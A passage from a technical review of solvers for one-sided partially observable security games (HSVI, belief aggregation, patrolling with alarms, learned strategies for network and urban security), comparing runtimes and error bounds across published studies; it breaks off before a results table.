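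Using HSVI as the reference makes the value error less certain, because HSVI's usual stopping rule limits the gap only at the starting belief, while the value error covers all beliefs, including ones HSVI may hardly have explored. The comparison also favors HSVI at the end of each run, because its error is measured against its own final answer.

Both solvers used a threshold of 0.01. If HSVI used its usual stopping rule, the threshold applied to the gap and guaranteed an error of at most 0.01 at the starting belief. For the solver based on representative beliefs, the threshold applied to the change in the last iteration, which guarantees only that the error is at most about 1, plus whatever the coarser set of beliefs adds. If either solver reached the two-hour limit before meeting the threshold, Hammar and Alpcan used the smallest threshold it had reached, so the standard could be looser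 for the hardest games than for the easy ones.

The games also differ despite their shared names. In Horák and colleagues' version, two pursuers move one cell at a time, and the game ends when they catch the evader. In Hammar and Alpcan's version, a single pursuer can search any cell at any step, and the evader reappears somewhere at random after each capture. The two studies' runtimes for a 3 × 4 grid are therefore for different problems.

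A looser target and a newer chip shorten the runtimes, while a discount factor of 0.99 usually lengthens them. Nobody has measured these effects separately on the same games, so the runtimes from the two studies can't be compared directly.

Runtime ratios within one study are more useful, since Hammar and Alpcan ran both solvers on the same games and machine. Even then, which solver is faster can depend on the target error. Their solver reached moderate accuracy sooner, but HSVI eventually achieved slightly lower errors. At a strict enough target, only HSVI would finish unless the other solver used a finer set of beliefs, which would make it slower.

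## Time to a fixed gap in pursuit, intrusion and patrolling games

The proof that HSVI terminates gives no useful estimate of its runtime on real games, so researchers have to measure it. Horák and colleagues timed the solver on pursuit, intrusion and patrolling games in 2017, and timed an improved version on the same kinds of game in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2020). Both studies measured the time until the gap at the starting belief fell to 1, with payoffs on a scale of 100.

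The 2020 runtimes below come from the preprint, which was followed by a journal version in 2023. The preprint describes the pursuit grid as 5×N or 8×N in places, but the grid is 3×N, as Horák's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games with Limited Partial Observability*, confirms. The preprint also gives 15 as the largest number of places in a patrolling game but reports results for 17. The 15 is probably left over from the 2017 paper, which has the same figure.

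### Pursuit on a grid

Two pursuers chase one evader on a grid three cells high and N cells wide. The pursuers start in the top left corner and the evader starts in the bottom right. At each step, all three move simultaneously to a neighbouring cell. The pursuers get a reward of 100 when one of them enters the evader's cell, and there are no other rewards.

A single controller directs both pursuers and knows where they are, but learns nothing about the evader except that it hasn't been captured yet. The evader sees the pursuers' positions but not the moves they are about to make. Two pursuers can't block three rows, so the evader may get past them and soon enter a cell they have just searched.

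The 2020 solver took 4.5 seconds with N = 3 and 10,267 seconds, or almost three hours, with N = 7. On average, runtime grew by a factor of about 6.9 per added column. With N = 8, the solver still had a gap of 1.245 after ten hours, short of the target of 1. That is unsurprising, because another factor of 6.9 would have meant nearly 20 hours. The unfinished run was still useful, since its strategies were provably within that gap of optimal.

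The 2017 solver's runtime grew from 9 seconds at N = 3 to 3.5 hours at N = 6, or about 11 times for each increase of one in N. It scaled about as well as the same group's earlier algorithm, which was designed only for pursuit games, so making the solver more general did little to worsen its scaling.

The number of states grew much more slowly than the runtime. It rose from 143 at N = 3 to 1,299 at N = 6, a factor of about 2.1 each time N increased by 1.

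### Intrusion through two checkpoints

In the intrusion games, an attacker tries to cross a network from a starting point to a target. Two checkpoint zones lie in between, each with W places, and each guard must stay inside one zone. If the attacker reaches the target without meeting a guard, the defender loses 100.

The attacker sees the guards and leaves a trace at each place it enters. The defender sees only the guards' positions and any traces they find. The attacker can stop for one move to wipe the trace away, but this delays its crossing. With a discount factor of 0.95, a one-step delay reduces the defender's loss from 100 to 95.

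A trace found by one guard can guide the others because one controller directs them all. If the guard in the first zone finds a trace at the top of the zone, the attacker has already passed and is more likely to be near the top of the second zone. The guard there should move up, but not always, because an attacker who expects this would head down instead.

The researchers varied W from 3 to 5 and tried two arrangements of guards, either one in each zone or two in the first zone and one in the second. These are the runtimes for the largest game and for a smaller one that proved difficult:

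| Guards in each zone | States | Transitions | 2017 runtime | 2020 runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 4,656 | 121,239 | 27 minutes | 560 seconds |
| 1 and 1 | 964 | 9,633 | 3.5 hours | 640 seconds |

The sizes fit zones of five places in a line. An extra guard then has five possible positions, which explains why the larger game has almost five times as many states. Each state also has 2.6 times as many transitions, which matches the average number of options for a guard who can stay or move to a neighbouring place, with two at each end of the line and three elsewhere.

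Horák and colleagues say the smaller game takes long to solve because its coordination problem is harder, as a single guard has to watch the whole first zone. This seems right, but how much it matters depends on the solver. The smaller game took almost eight times as long as the larger one in 2017 and only 14% longer in 2020.

### Patrols on random maps

In the patrolling games, one guard walks around a map and an attack on a target takes a fixed number of steps. If the guard reaches the target in that time, the attack fails and nobody gains or loses. Otherwise the defender loses the target's value. The attacker sees where the guard is and can wait as long as it likes before attacking. The guard doesn't know whether an attack has begun.

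The researchers generated the maps by connecting each pair of places with probability 0.25. They varied the number of places and made attacks last three or four steps.

The largest patrolling game in 2017 had 856 states. This is exactly the number we get by counting 15 positions for the guard, each combined with either no attack or an attack on one of the 14 other places with one to four steps left, and adding one state for a finished game:

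```
15 × (1 + 14 × 4) + 1 = 856
```

The guard knows its own position, so its belief covers only the 57 possibilities in the brackets. With three-step attacks there would be 43 possibilities and 646 states.

In 2020, the solver took at most 305.5 seconds on every game with three-step attacks. With four-step attacks and 17 places, it reached the target gap within ten hours on only 70% of the maps, so each of the other 30% took more than 117 times as long as the slowest three-step game. By the same count, lengthening the attack from three steps to four on a 17-place map increases the number of states by only about a third, from 834 to 1,106.

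The 2017 solver needed up to 12 minutes for three-step attacks. For four-step attacks, researchers tested it on maps with up to 15 places, and it did worst at 13, where it solved 60% of the games. Larger random maps are therefore not always harder, and a map's layout can matter more than an extra place or two.

### Why state counts predict runtime poorly

HSVI's runtime is roughly the number of updates multiplied by the time per update. The number of states is only loosely related to either.

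The time per update depends on the single-stage linear programmes, which contain only the states that the defender considers possible. In the pursuit game at N = 7, there are at most 21 such states, one for each cell where the evader might be.

The number of *joint actions*, the combinations of moves by all the defender's units, has a more direct effect. A third pursuer would raise it from 16 to 64. A patrolling guard on a random map with 17 places has about five options on average, including staying put. If the solver has stored 1,000 vectors for every situation that could follow, the programme needs up to 16,000 variables to choose continuations for the two pursuers, but only about 5,000 for the guard.

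The number of updates depends on how many beliefs the solver has to examine and how far ahead it has to look. The space of beliefs grows exponentially with the *belief dimension*, the number of states the defender considers possible. But across different kinds of games, a larger belief dimension doesn't always mean a longer runtime. The patrolling games with 15 places and three-step attacks have a belief dimension of 43 and took about five minutes at most, while the pursuit game, with a belief dimension of at most 21, took almost three hours.

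A likely reason is that an attacker on a patrolled map makes only one real decision. Once the attack starts, its target is fixed and the time left counts down. An evader chooses a new move at every step, from every cell where it might be, so it has many more ways to change what the pursuers should believe.

Attack duration affects solving time more than its contribution to the number of states would suggest, because an attack's success depends on the guard's route while the attack is under way. With five options per step, a guard has 125 possible routes over three steps and 625 over four. The defender has to randomize over these routes so that no starting time is especially attractive to the attacker, and each route overlaps with the routes for attacks that start slightly earlier or later.

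Coordination can outweigh all of this, as in the two intrusion games. The larger game has more states and more joint actions, so each of its updates probably takes longer, but it finished slightly sooner, so it must have needed fewer updates. As a rough illustration, if the guards stood at random places in a zone of five, an attacker would get past one guard with probability 0.8 and past two guards at different places with probability 0.6. With two guards, fewer games reach the second zone, and HSVI gives less weight to beliefs that are unlikely to arise.

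A user can easily count a game's joint actions, possible hidden states and attack steps before running a solver. But nobody has a similar count for coordination, so the user can't reliably predict a new game's runtime from its description. Runtime growth within one family of games, such as the factor of 6.9 per column, is a better guide, though that factor comes from a few grid sizes with the same starting positions.

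### Where the time goes

Linear programmes and pruning took about 85% of the 2020 solver's runtime, so doubling the speed of both would make the whole solver only about 1.7 times as fast. If they took no time, the solver would be at most 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7 times as fast. In the pursuit game, even that speedup would not quite offset the runtime added by one more column.

Pruning is slow partly because it requires solving more linear programmes. To decide whether a point in the upper bound is still needed, the solver computes the bound at that point's belief by solving a small linear programme. Horák checks every point whenever the set has grown by 10%. If the set grows from 1,000 points to 1,100, the solver solves 1,100 small programmes for 100 new points, or 11 for each. Waiting for growth of 20%, as in 2017, reduces this to six but leaves more redundant points in the stage-game programmes. Pruning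 the lower bound is faster because the solver only compares a new vector with the old ones state by state.

The starting bounds affected runtime more than any likely improvement in the linear programmes would. Careful initialisation made pursuit games about ten times faster to solve, which offsets the added runtime of slightly more than one extra column.

Suppose the upper bound starts out 10 too high at every belief. Each step of look-ahead multiplies this error by 0.95, so by discounting alone the search has to look about 45 steps ahead to reduce it to 1. HSVI does this one belief at a time, solving two stage games for each. Initialisation helps so much because it reduces the same kind of error by sweeping over the states of a simpler game without beliefs.

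The 2017 solver stopped initialising its bounds when a sweep changed every value by less than 0.025, or after 20 seconds. At a discount factor of 0.95, the first condition leaves an error of less than 0.5 in the simpler game's values, which is small compared with the target gap of 1. But reducing an error of 100 to 0.5 can take just over 100 sweeps. For the upper bound, each sweep solves a small simultaneous-move game in every state, so the pursuit game at N = 6 could need more than 130,000 of these solutions. The time limit may well have left larger games with poor starting bounds, which would make the runtime appear to grow faster with size than it needs to.

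Good initialisation can't remove all of the initial gap. Even an exact solution of the simpler game gives the value for a defender who sees the attacker, so HSVI still has to compute how much worse the defender does without seeing the attacker.

### Solvers built for patrols

Researchers solved patrolling games with specialised methods for years before HSVI could handle them. The early models, by Basilico, Gatti, Amigoni and others, assumed that neither side cares when an attack happens. Vorobeychik, An and colleagues objected in *Computing Solutions in Infinite-Horizon Discounted Adversarial Patrolling Games* that even patient attackers prefer to strike sooner, and that defenders want to delay attacks.

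Assuming that an attacker has unlimited patience can make useful patrols look worthless. In a harbour whose two most valuable targets are worth 1 each, such an attacker waits until the patrol boat commits to one target and then strikes the other, so it gets 1 whatever the defender does. A planner who assumes this attacker has no reason to send the boat out. But if the attacker's discount factor is 0.5, covering each of the two targets half the time reduces the attacker's payoff to 1/2.

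Discounting makes the defender's problem harder, because the best patrol may depend on more than the guard's current position. Vorobeychik and colleagues prove this with a three-place map. Places 1 and 2 are worth 1 each, and place 3 is worth nothing. The guard can move between places 1 and 2, or stay at either, but can never leave place 3. An attack takes one step. The defender's discount factor is 0.1 and the attacker's is 0.9, so the defender would gain a lot from persuading the attacker to wait.

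Suppose the guard has no memory, and at each step goes to (or stays at) each of places 1 and 2 with probability p, and goes to place 3 with probability 1 − 2p. An immediate attack is worth 1 − p to the attacker. The alternative is to wait until the guard is stuck at place 3 and then take 1 without risk. The value V of waiting satisfies

```
V = 0.9 · ((1 − 2p) + 2p · V)
```

Waiting is at least as good as attacking when p is between about 0.131 and 0.425. The defender does best at the upper end, where the guard takes longest to get stuck, and loses about 0.016. (The paper puts this loss at 0.08 or more, but solving its equations gives 0.016.)

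A guard who can count rounds does better by covering places 1 and 2 evenly for two rounds and then going to place 3. The attacker prefers to wait, because 0.9² = 0.81 is more than the 0.5 it would expect from attacking at once, and the defender loses only 0.1² = 0.01. The guard can extend the two rounds to six, since 0.9⁶ = 0.53 is still more than 0.5. This reduces the loss to 0.000001, so the paper's conclusion holds despite the error.

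Vorobeychik and colleagues let the guard's next move depend on its last K positions. On a map of 15 places with four possible next positions from each, there are 15 possible histories for K = 1, 240 for K = 3 and 3,840 for K = 5. For each history, the solver computes the probability that the guard reaches a given target before an attack finishes. If a guard at A moves to B with probability 0.3 at each step and otherwise stays, it first arrives at B on the second step with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Both factors are unknowns in the solver, so an attack lasting n steps produces products of up to n unknowns.

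They compared three ways of solving it. The most direct is a non-linear programme with yes-or-no variables for the attacker's choices. A mixed-integer linear programme that approximates it, with a guarantee on the quality of the result, was much faster. For zero-sum games, a specialised non-linear programme was much faster still. But products of unknowns generally make a problem non-convex, so standard software may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. *Solving Adversarial Patrolling Games with Bounded Error* (2014) presents another specialised method from the same period.

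HSVI doesn't require a fixed memory length K. In a patrol without alarms, the guard learns nothing until it catches someone, so its belief depends only on its own past moves and the attacker's strategy. That belief and the promise carried from one step to the next summarise a history of any length. HSVI's upper bound also applies to every patrol, including those with unlimited memory. A solver for a fixed K can find a good patrol without showing how much a longer memory would improve it.

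Horák and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their runtimes for three-step attacks were generally shorter than those reported for the specialised solver. They did not run both solvers on the same computer, so this is only rough evidence that a general method was already competitive on small maps.

### Patrols with alarms

An alarm can make a patrolling game much easier to solve. In *Coordinating Multiple Defensive Resources in Patrolling Games with Alarm Systems*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues study alarms that sound when an attack starts but may not identify its exact location. They assume no false alarms or missed attacks. The attacker sees where the guards are before deciding whether to strike.

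In this model, the guards should choose good posts, stay there until an alarm sounds, and then respond. The attacker can wait to strike until the guards are in the positions from which they respond worst, so a patrol that moves between positions can't do better than standing still in the best one.

Suppose five equally valuable places lie in a row, an attack takes two steps, and the same alarm sounds wherever the attack is. A guard in the middle can cover both places on one side, but not all four. Picking a side at random stops half of all attacks. A guard who walks up and down the row stops none, because the attacker waits until the guard is at one end and attacks the other.

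The solver can therefore split the game into two parts. It computes the best response to each alarm from a given set of posts, then picks the posts where this response is worth most. Computing the response is still hard, even with one guard on a map without loops, because the guard must choose among routes that reach different targets in time.

Finding the smallest number of guards needed can also be hard. In the row of five places, one guard in the middle can reach any place within two steps. If attacks took only one step, the defender would need two guards, at the second and fourth places. On general maps, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a number within a constant factor of the minimum unless P = NP. On trees and closed loops, which Basilico and colleagues use to represent docks and borders, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the exact minimum.

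Their algorithms for coordinating the guards' responses scaled to more than 100 targets and 15 guards, with a negligible optimality gap, while HSVI failed on some maps with one guard and 17 places. The two results concern different problems, and the perfect alarm helps explain the difference in scale. With a perfect alarm, silence means that there is no attack, so the guards don't have to reason about hidden attacks while they wait.

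This advantage disappears if the alarm can miss attacks, because silence no longer rules out an attack. The problem is then PSPACE-hard even with one guard. Basilico and colleagues report from earlier work that staying put remains optimal when misses are rare, but that walking a circuit of targets becomes better as they get more common. The 2017 HSVI solver can handle missed attacks and false alarms by treating each signal as an observation. Each additional signal increases the size of the stage-game programmes and the number of beliefs that can follow each move.

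## Larger games through coarser beliefs and learned strategies

HSVI must keep visiting new beliefs until its bounds meet, and it had not finished the 3 × 8 pursuit grid after ten hours. Researchers have reached larger games by simplifying the beliefs, or by training neural networks to play without calculating the game's value. Both approaches weaken the guarantee, so the size of a "solved" game means little unless we know how the result was measured.

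### Rounding beliefs to a grid

Hammar and Alpcan call their solver SAB, short for Shapley iteration with aggregated beliefs. It works as follows:

1. Choose a finite set of *representative beliefs* and a rule that assigns every other belief to one of them, such as the nearest.
2. Give each representative a starting value.
3. Solve the stage game at each representative. Wherever play would lead to a new belief, use the value of that belief's representative.
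4. Repeat step 3 until no value changes by more than a chosen threshold.
5. Estimate the value of any other belief by the value of its representative.

The rule in step 1 may also split a belief among several representatives, in which case step 5 takes a weighted average. If rep(b′) is the representative of the next belief b′, step 3 computes

```
V_new(x) = max over π₁, min over π₂ of
           [ expected reward now + γ · Σ Pr(a₁, o) · V(rep(b′)) ]
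```

This is the equation for the exact value function with b′ replaced by rep(b′). The result is an ordinary game with finitely many states, one for each representative. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that repeating this kind of update converges.

The thief game shows the effect of rounding. The thief picks a new hiding place every night, so the guard's belief tomorrow is the probability that the thief chooses the vault. In equilibrium that probability is 1/3, and the guard loses 33.3 a night, or 333.3 in total.

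Suppose the representatives are 0, 1/2 and 1. A thief who chooses the vault with probability 1/3 is then treated as choosing it with probability 1/2. Against a thief who does choose it with probability 1/2, the guard can stay at the vault and lose only 25 a night. The coarse game's value at its worst representative is therefore −250, which is 83.3 above the true value at belief 1/3.

| Resolution ρ | Representatives | Nightly loss at the worst one | Total loss |
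|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 25 | 250 |
| 3 | 4 | 33.3 | 333.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 250 |
| 10 | 11 | 30 | 300 |
| 100 | 101 | 33 | 330 |

The grid with ρ = 3 is exact at its representatives because one of them is 1/3. Moving to ρ = 4 makes the answer worse, so a finer grid isn't always more accurate, but Hammar and Alpcan prove that the error goes to zero as ρ goes to infinity. The error in this example always favours the guard, but in other games it can go either way. SAB's value is therefore only an estimate, whereas HSVI's two functions bound the true value from above and below.

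### Where the error bound comes from

Let ε be the most that the true value V\* varies among beliefs that share a representative. Each rounding then changes the value of future play by at most ε. The coarse game rounds once per stage and discounts later stages, so the errors add up to at most

```
ε + γε + γ²ε + …  =  ε / (1 − γ)
```

With representatives 0, 1/2 and 1, the thief game has ε = 25, because V\* falls from −300 to −325 between belief 0 and belief 1/4. The bound is 25/0.1 = 250, and the largest actual error is 100. With ρ = 3, ε is 16.7 and the bound is 167, but the largest actual error is 16.7. The bound covers the worst case, in which every rounding causes the largest possible error in the same direction, and that didn't happen here.

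A user can't calculate ε without knowing V\*, but can bound it using HSVI's limit on how steeply V\* changes with the belief. In the thief game, that limit is κ = 500 per unit of distance between beliefs. To guarantee an error of at most 10, ε has to be at most 1, so beliefs that share a representative can be at most 0.002 apart. That takes a resolution of ρ = 1,000, although ρ = 3 happened to give errors below 17 in the same game.

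The bound also covers only the value. Unlike HSVI's lower bound, SAB's values do not come with strategies that guarantee them, so a defender who recomputes the best stage strategy from them each night can make the same mistake as the guard who knows V\* exactly and always chooses the shop.

### How many representatives a grid needs

Hammar and Alpcan's default grid contains every belief whose probabilities are whole multiples of 1/ρ. With n states, the number of these beliefs is the number of ways to distribute ρ identical units among n states:

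```
(ρ + n − 1)! / ( ρ! · (n − 1)! )
```

| States | ρ = 2 | ρ = 10 | ρ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 11 | 51 |
| 5 | 15 | 1,001 | 316,251 |
| 12 | 78 | 352,716 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 501 | 125,751 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10⁷¹ |

Each sweep solves one linear programme per representative. If the largest change starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% a sweep, as it can with γ = 0.99, reaching a threshold of 0.01 takes about 460 sweeps, or about 460,000 linear programmes for 1,001 representatives. A full grid is therefore practical only for a handful of states. Unlike with HSVI, the user controls the amount of computation, and can choose a small set of representatives or place more of them among the beliefs that matter most.

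### The comparison with HSVI

Hammar and Alpcan tested three families of games, each with a size N from 1 to 4.

In the stopping game, an attacker tries to compromise the N components of a network, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2. At each step the defender can wait or reset the whole network. The defender sees between 0 and 9 security alerts, on average about 1.7 when the network is clean and 5.3 when anything is compromised, whether that is one component or all of them. Waiting costs the defender more the more components are compromised, with the cost growing slightly faster than their number. Resetting a compromised network earns a small reward, and resetting a clean one costs the same amount. (The printed formula makes waiting with compromised components a gain, but then a defender who always waited could never lose, and the plotted values are negative.)

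The pursuit game is the one described earlier, in which a single pursuer can search any cell of a 3 × N grid and the evader reappears after each capture. In the patrolling game, the attacker moves along the links of a random map and has to spend three steps in a row at one target without being detected. The patroller can visit any target at any step, while the guard in Horák and colleagues' version has to walk there.

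These are the mean times, over the four sizes, to reach a value error of 10 or less:

| Game | SAB (seconds) | HSVI (seconds) | HSVI's time divided by SAB's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | 6.9 | 10.6 | 1.5 |
| Pursuit | 35.3 | 153.9 | 4.4 |
| Patrolling | 55.8 | 321.9 | 5.8 |
| Average | 32.6 | 162.1 | 5.0 |

SAB took 79% less time than HSVI on average, but HSVI was slightly more accurate when both had time to finish. The 79% depends mostly on the patrolling games, because they took the longest. Averaging the percentage savings of the three game families instead gives 65%.

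The games are also very small, with at most five states in the stopping games and 12 in the pursuit games. HSVI had already solved a pursuit game, under different rules, with 21 possible positions for the evader. The experiment is good evidence that SAB reaches a rough answer sooner on small games with γ = 0.99. It doesn't show that a full grid would work for the larger pursuit and patrolling games, and the counts above suggest it wouldn't.

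### A network of 500 components

SAB's largest test was a stopping game with 500 components and 10,000 possible observations. HSVI's stage programme has a variable for every combination of defender action, observation and next state. For this game, that would be about ten million variables, before counting any stored vectors.

A full grid is also impossible, so Hammar and Alpcan used 100 representative beliefs, all of which divide the probability between having no compromised components and having exactly one. They chose these beliefs because the defender is mostly uncertain between those two states.

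This shortcut suits this game. If the attacker attacks at every step after a reset and the defender waits five steps regardless of alerts, two or more components are compromised with probability 0.26. But the alerts would usually prompt an earlier reset, and a defender who let all 500 components fall would lose about 2,400 per step. The right response is also the same reset whether two components are compromised or two hundred. The shortcut wouldn't suit a game in which the defender has to find and repair particular machines.

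The baseline was neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), in which each side trains a neural network to do well against the opponent's average past behaviour. Hammar and Alpcan ran both methods with five random seeds and measured approximate exploitability, which uses learned opponents in place of perfect ones. SAB reached low exploitability sooner. The researchers acknowledge that part of this lead comes from the hint about which beliefs matter, which NFSP did not receive. The result shows how useful knowledge of a game's structure can be, but it is weaker evidence of how the two methods compare without that knowledge.

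### One probability per machine

A defender of a computer network has to consider every set of machines an intruder might control, and the number of sets doubles with each added machine. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2019), in *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, replace the defender's belief over these sets with one number per machine, the probability that the intruder controls it.

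In their game, the attacker starts at machine 1 and tries to reach the last machine at the lowest total cost. At each stage the attacker picks a route there from any machine already under control, and the defender puts a *honeypot*, a decoy that detects intruders, on one link. If the route avoids the honeypot, the attacker reaches the last machine and the game ends. Otherwise that link costs more, and the attacker keeps the machines reached so far and chooses again. A link from machine i to machine j costs j − i, or j(j − i) with the honeypot, so going from machine 3 to machine 5 costs 2 normally and 10 with the honeypot.

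With 10 machines this game has 257 states, and with 17 it has 32,769. The compact version needs 17 numbers.

These numbers don't record how infections are correlated. Suppose machines A and B are each infected with probability 1/2. The attacker might hold both or neither with equal probability, or might always hold exactly one. The chance that the attacker has at least one foothold is 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second. The solver has to use one of these beliefs, so at every stage it lets the attacker choose the compatible belief that is worst for the defender.

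This extra freedom can only lower the defender's payoff, so the compact game's value is a proven lower bound on the original game's value. HSVI can still close the gap between its bounds on the compact game, but its upper bound there doesn't apply to the original game, so a small gap doesn't show how much the summary lowers the defender's payoff.

The compact game also needs new ways to store values. Beliefs about which machines are infected form a square for two machines, a cube for three, and a shape with 131,072 corners for 17. HSVI would normally need every corner as a starting point for its upper bound. Horák and colleagues need only one starting point, because controlling one more machine never raises the attacker's remaining cost. The stage programme works with the probability of each route and never lists the sets of infected machines.

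In tests on random networks with a target gap of 0.1, the original HSVI was competitive with the compact solver on small networks and sometimes faster. On a computer with 32 GB of memory, it ran out of memory on half of the networks with 11 machines. The compact solver needed less than 1 GB even on networks with 17 machines.

On 100 networks of each size from 5 to 10 machines, the compact strategy's guaranteed payoff was always within 1% of the original solver's upper bound. The 1% probably overstates the loss, since part of that difference comes from the original solver's own gap. The original solver could not handle larger networks, so the loss for 11 to 17 machines is unknown. The loss could also be much larger in a game where the combination of infected machines matters more.

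### Observing through a neural network

*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) adapts HSVI to a player who observes the world only through a neural network that classifies data from cameras or other sensors. Positions are continuous, so there are infinitely many states as well as infinitely many beliefs. A common type of network gives the same output throughout each of a finite number of flat-sided regions, so the solver can store a value for each region instead of each state.

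The lower and upper bounds still hold, but the researchers acknowledge that cutting up regions and comparing them takes a lot of computation. The same group then used the stored bounds to choose moves during play in *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2024), where each player solves one linear programme per stage. The less informed player carries a promise from stage to stage, as in Horák's method, and the strategies keep their guarantee at the starting belief.

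A player who assumes a particular opponent strategy may wrongly rule out possible states and can even end up with an empty belief. Yan and colleagues prevent this by assuming that the opponent picks every action with equal probability. The payoff guarantee holds whatever the opponent does, but the belief grows to cover many states, which makes the programmes larger.

Their example is a pursuit in which the pursuer's network outputs only which of nine cells the pursuer is in, and nothing about the evader's position. After a two-hour limit, the bounds on the value were 5.07 and 6.07, with a reward of 100 for a capture. The gap of 1 is similar to the target gap in Horák and colleagues' experiments, but here it is between a sixth and a fifth of the value. The discount factor is 0.7, so rewards after 13 steps count for less than 1% of their full worth, while at 0.95 it takes 90 steps to reach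 that point. The solver used the full two hours even though this game is effectively far shorter.

### Learned best responses on networks of 10,000 devices

Strategy generation computes a best response in every round. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) replace the exact calculation with reinforcement learning, which scales to much larger games. This loses the bounds that exact best responses provide, because a learned response may miss a better reply.

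*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents MetaDOAR, a method of this kind for computer networks. An ordinary learner has to consider actions on every device, whereas MetaDOAR first scores the devices and passes only the most promising ones to the learner. The number it passes on grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so in the main experiments it was one device out of 10, three out of 1,000 and four out of 10,000. MetaDOAR also saves its estimates of how good each action is and reuses them when little has changed nearby.

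The tests ran in a simulator of attacks modelled on Volt Typhoon, a hacking group. The baselines included DOAR, which is the same learner without the device filter, and five other learning methods. Lanier and Vorobeychik report the average utility of the two players, divided by the number of devices:

| Devices | MetaDOAR | DOAR | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.5 | 24.9 | 50.0 |
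| 50 | 2.97 | 0.01 | 2.27 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.140 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

MetaDOAR came first at every size, though the differences at 10 devices are well within the error bars and each figure comes from only two random seeds. At 20,000 devices, where the evaluation covered only speed and memory, several baselines ran out of memory.

A bigger problem is that average utility doesn't measure how close a pair of strategies is to equilibrium. The paper defines the game as zero-sum, in which case the two players' utilities always average to zero, so the positive averages must come from payoffs that aren't zero-sum. Even with such payoffs, two players who both play badly might each do well. The results show that the filter reduces the computation needed for learning and that players who use it earn more, but not how much a determined attacker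 could gain against the defender.

Lanier and Vorobeychik prove a bound on the loss from the filter. If leaving out devices never reduces the value of the best available action by more than Δ, the player loses at most Δ/(1 − γ) in total. This has the same form as the bound for rounded beliefs. At their discount factor of γ = 0.99, a Δ of 0.1 allows a loss of 10. The proof assumes that the learner estimates every action's value perfectly and can work out the true state from its observations. It does not cover errors from the saved estimates, which they have not bounded, and nobody has measured Δ.

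A simulator can also be wrong about the network it represents. *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes a platform that tests for this. It builds a working copy of a network from software containers, runs real attacks such as password guessing on the copy, and fits a model to the measurements. A learner then trains on the model, where an action takes milliseconds instead of minutes, and the platform tests the resulting strategy on the copy. Two of the copied networks had 31 and 64 machines. The strategies did slightly worse on the copy than in the model, and much better than fixed rules such as resetting a machine after every serious alert. Hammar hasn't tried them on a live network. The networks tested are far smaller than 10,000 devices, but these tests can reveal errors in the model that a solver's gap cannot, because the gap is measured only within the model.

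### City roads without best responses

On road networks, where an attacker chooses a route and the defender places checkpoints, finding a best response is NP-hard, and learned best responses are often poor. *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (Zhuang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) avoids best responses. Its method, TSO, adjusts both sides' strategies to minimise a single quantity that is lowest at an equilibrium. It uses the fact that, when each player gets a small bonus for randomising, the players are in equilibrium exactly when each player's actions all have the same marginal value to that player.

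Earlier versions of this idea needed a probability for every action, which is impractical when the actions are all the routes through a city. TSO instead builds a route one intersection at a time. A neural network gives the probability of each turn, and the route's probability is the product of the turn probabilities.

Training can get stuck when one route does well early by chance. In networks of this type, the strength of an update to an action with probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Once a route dominates, later evidence against it barely changes its probability. TSO therefore draws a route, sets it aside, and learns from a different one drawn next. The more a route dominates, the more often TSO sets it aside, which gives other routes a chance to improve.

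Zhuang and colleagues could measure true exploitability on games small enough to list every action, which had at most 64 intersections, 20,029 routes and 22,500 checkpoint placements. On these games, TSO ended with about the same exploitability as the earlier method that lists every action, and both did far better than PSRO. TSO reached that level faster than the earlier method on the 64-intersection games.

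The large game has 10,000 intersections, 31,660 roads and one checkpoint. Exploitability was infeasible to compute, so the researchers played the trained strategies against each other, 1,000 times for each pairing. Training took four days for TSO and about two weeks for PSRO. Attackers got past TSO's defender between 68% and 75% of the time, and past every other defender, including PSRO's, at least 98.9% of the time. PSRO's defender did no better than placing the checkpoint at random. TSO's attacker beat TSO's defender 75.0% of the time and an untrained attacker beat it 72.6% of the time, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

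TSO learned a much better defence than PSRO did, but the comparison leaves out older exact methods. SNARES, the 2013 solver, took 27 seconds to solve a game with one checkpoint on a map of Mumbai with 9,503 intersections. The maps and rules differ, but the gap between seconds and days is large enough to justify a direct comparison.

The large game may not need strategy generation, because the defender has one checkpoint and all exits are worth the same to the attacker. If the defender has to close at least k roads to cut every starting point off from every exit, putting the checkpoint on one of those k roads at random catches any attacker with probability at least 1/k. Without a limit on route length, no defender can guarantee more, because there are also k routes that share no road. Standard minimum-cut algorithms find the k roads quickly on a map of this size. The game's limit of 100 steps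 per route only makes the attacker's task harder, so the 1/k guarantee still holds. With several checkpoints and exits of different value, this method no longer works, and TSO's approach would be more useful.

### Pursuit on maps the pursuers have never seen

A city's road map changes whenever a street closes, and recomputing a pursuit strategy takes time. *R2PS* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains one neural network on many maps so that it can guide two pursuers on a new map without further training.

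They start from the game in which everyone sees everything. A table gives the worst-case number of steps to capture for each arrangement of pursuers and evader. They prove that strategies based on this table are optimal, even if the evader sees each of the pursuers' moves before replying. On a map with 2,065 places, the table has 2,065³, or about 8.8 billion, entries.

In the harder game, the pursuers see the evader only when it is within two steps. They know where the chase began, and they keep a belief about where the evader could have gone since, which they update by assuming it moves at random. They choose the move with the lowest average capture time according to the table. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the proof no longer applies, because the table assumes the pursuers will see the evader from the next step on.

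The network learns to improve on this rule by playing against the full-information evader on 300 training maps. In the test, the pursuers succeed if one of them gets next to the evader within 128 steps. The PSRO pursuers trained directly on the test maps, which the new network had never encountered. These are the success rates on six of the ten maps:

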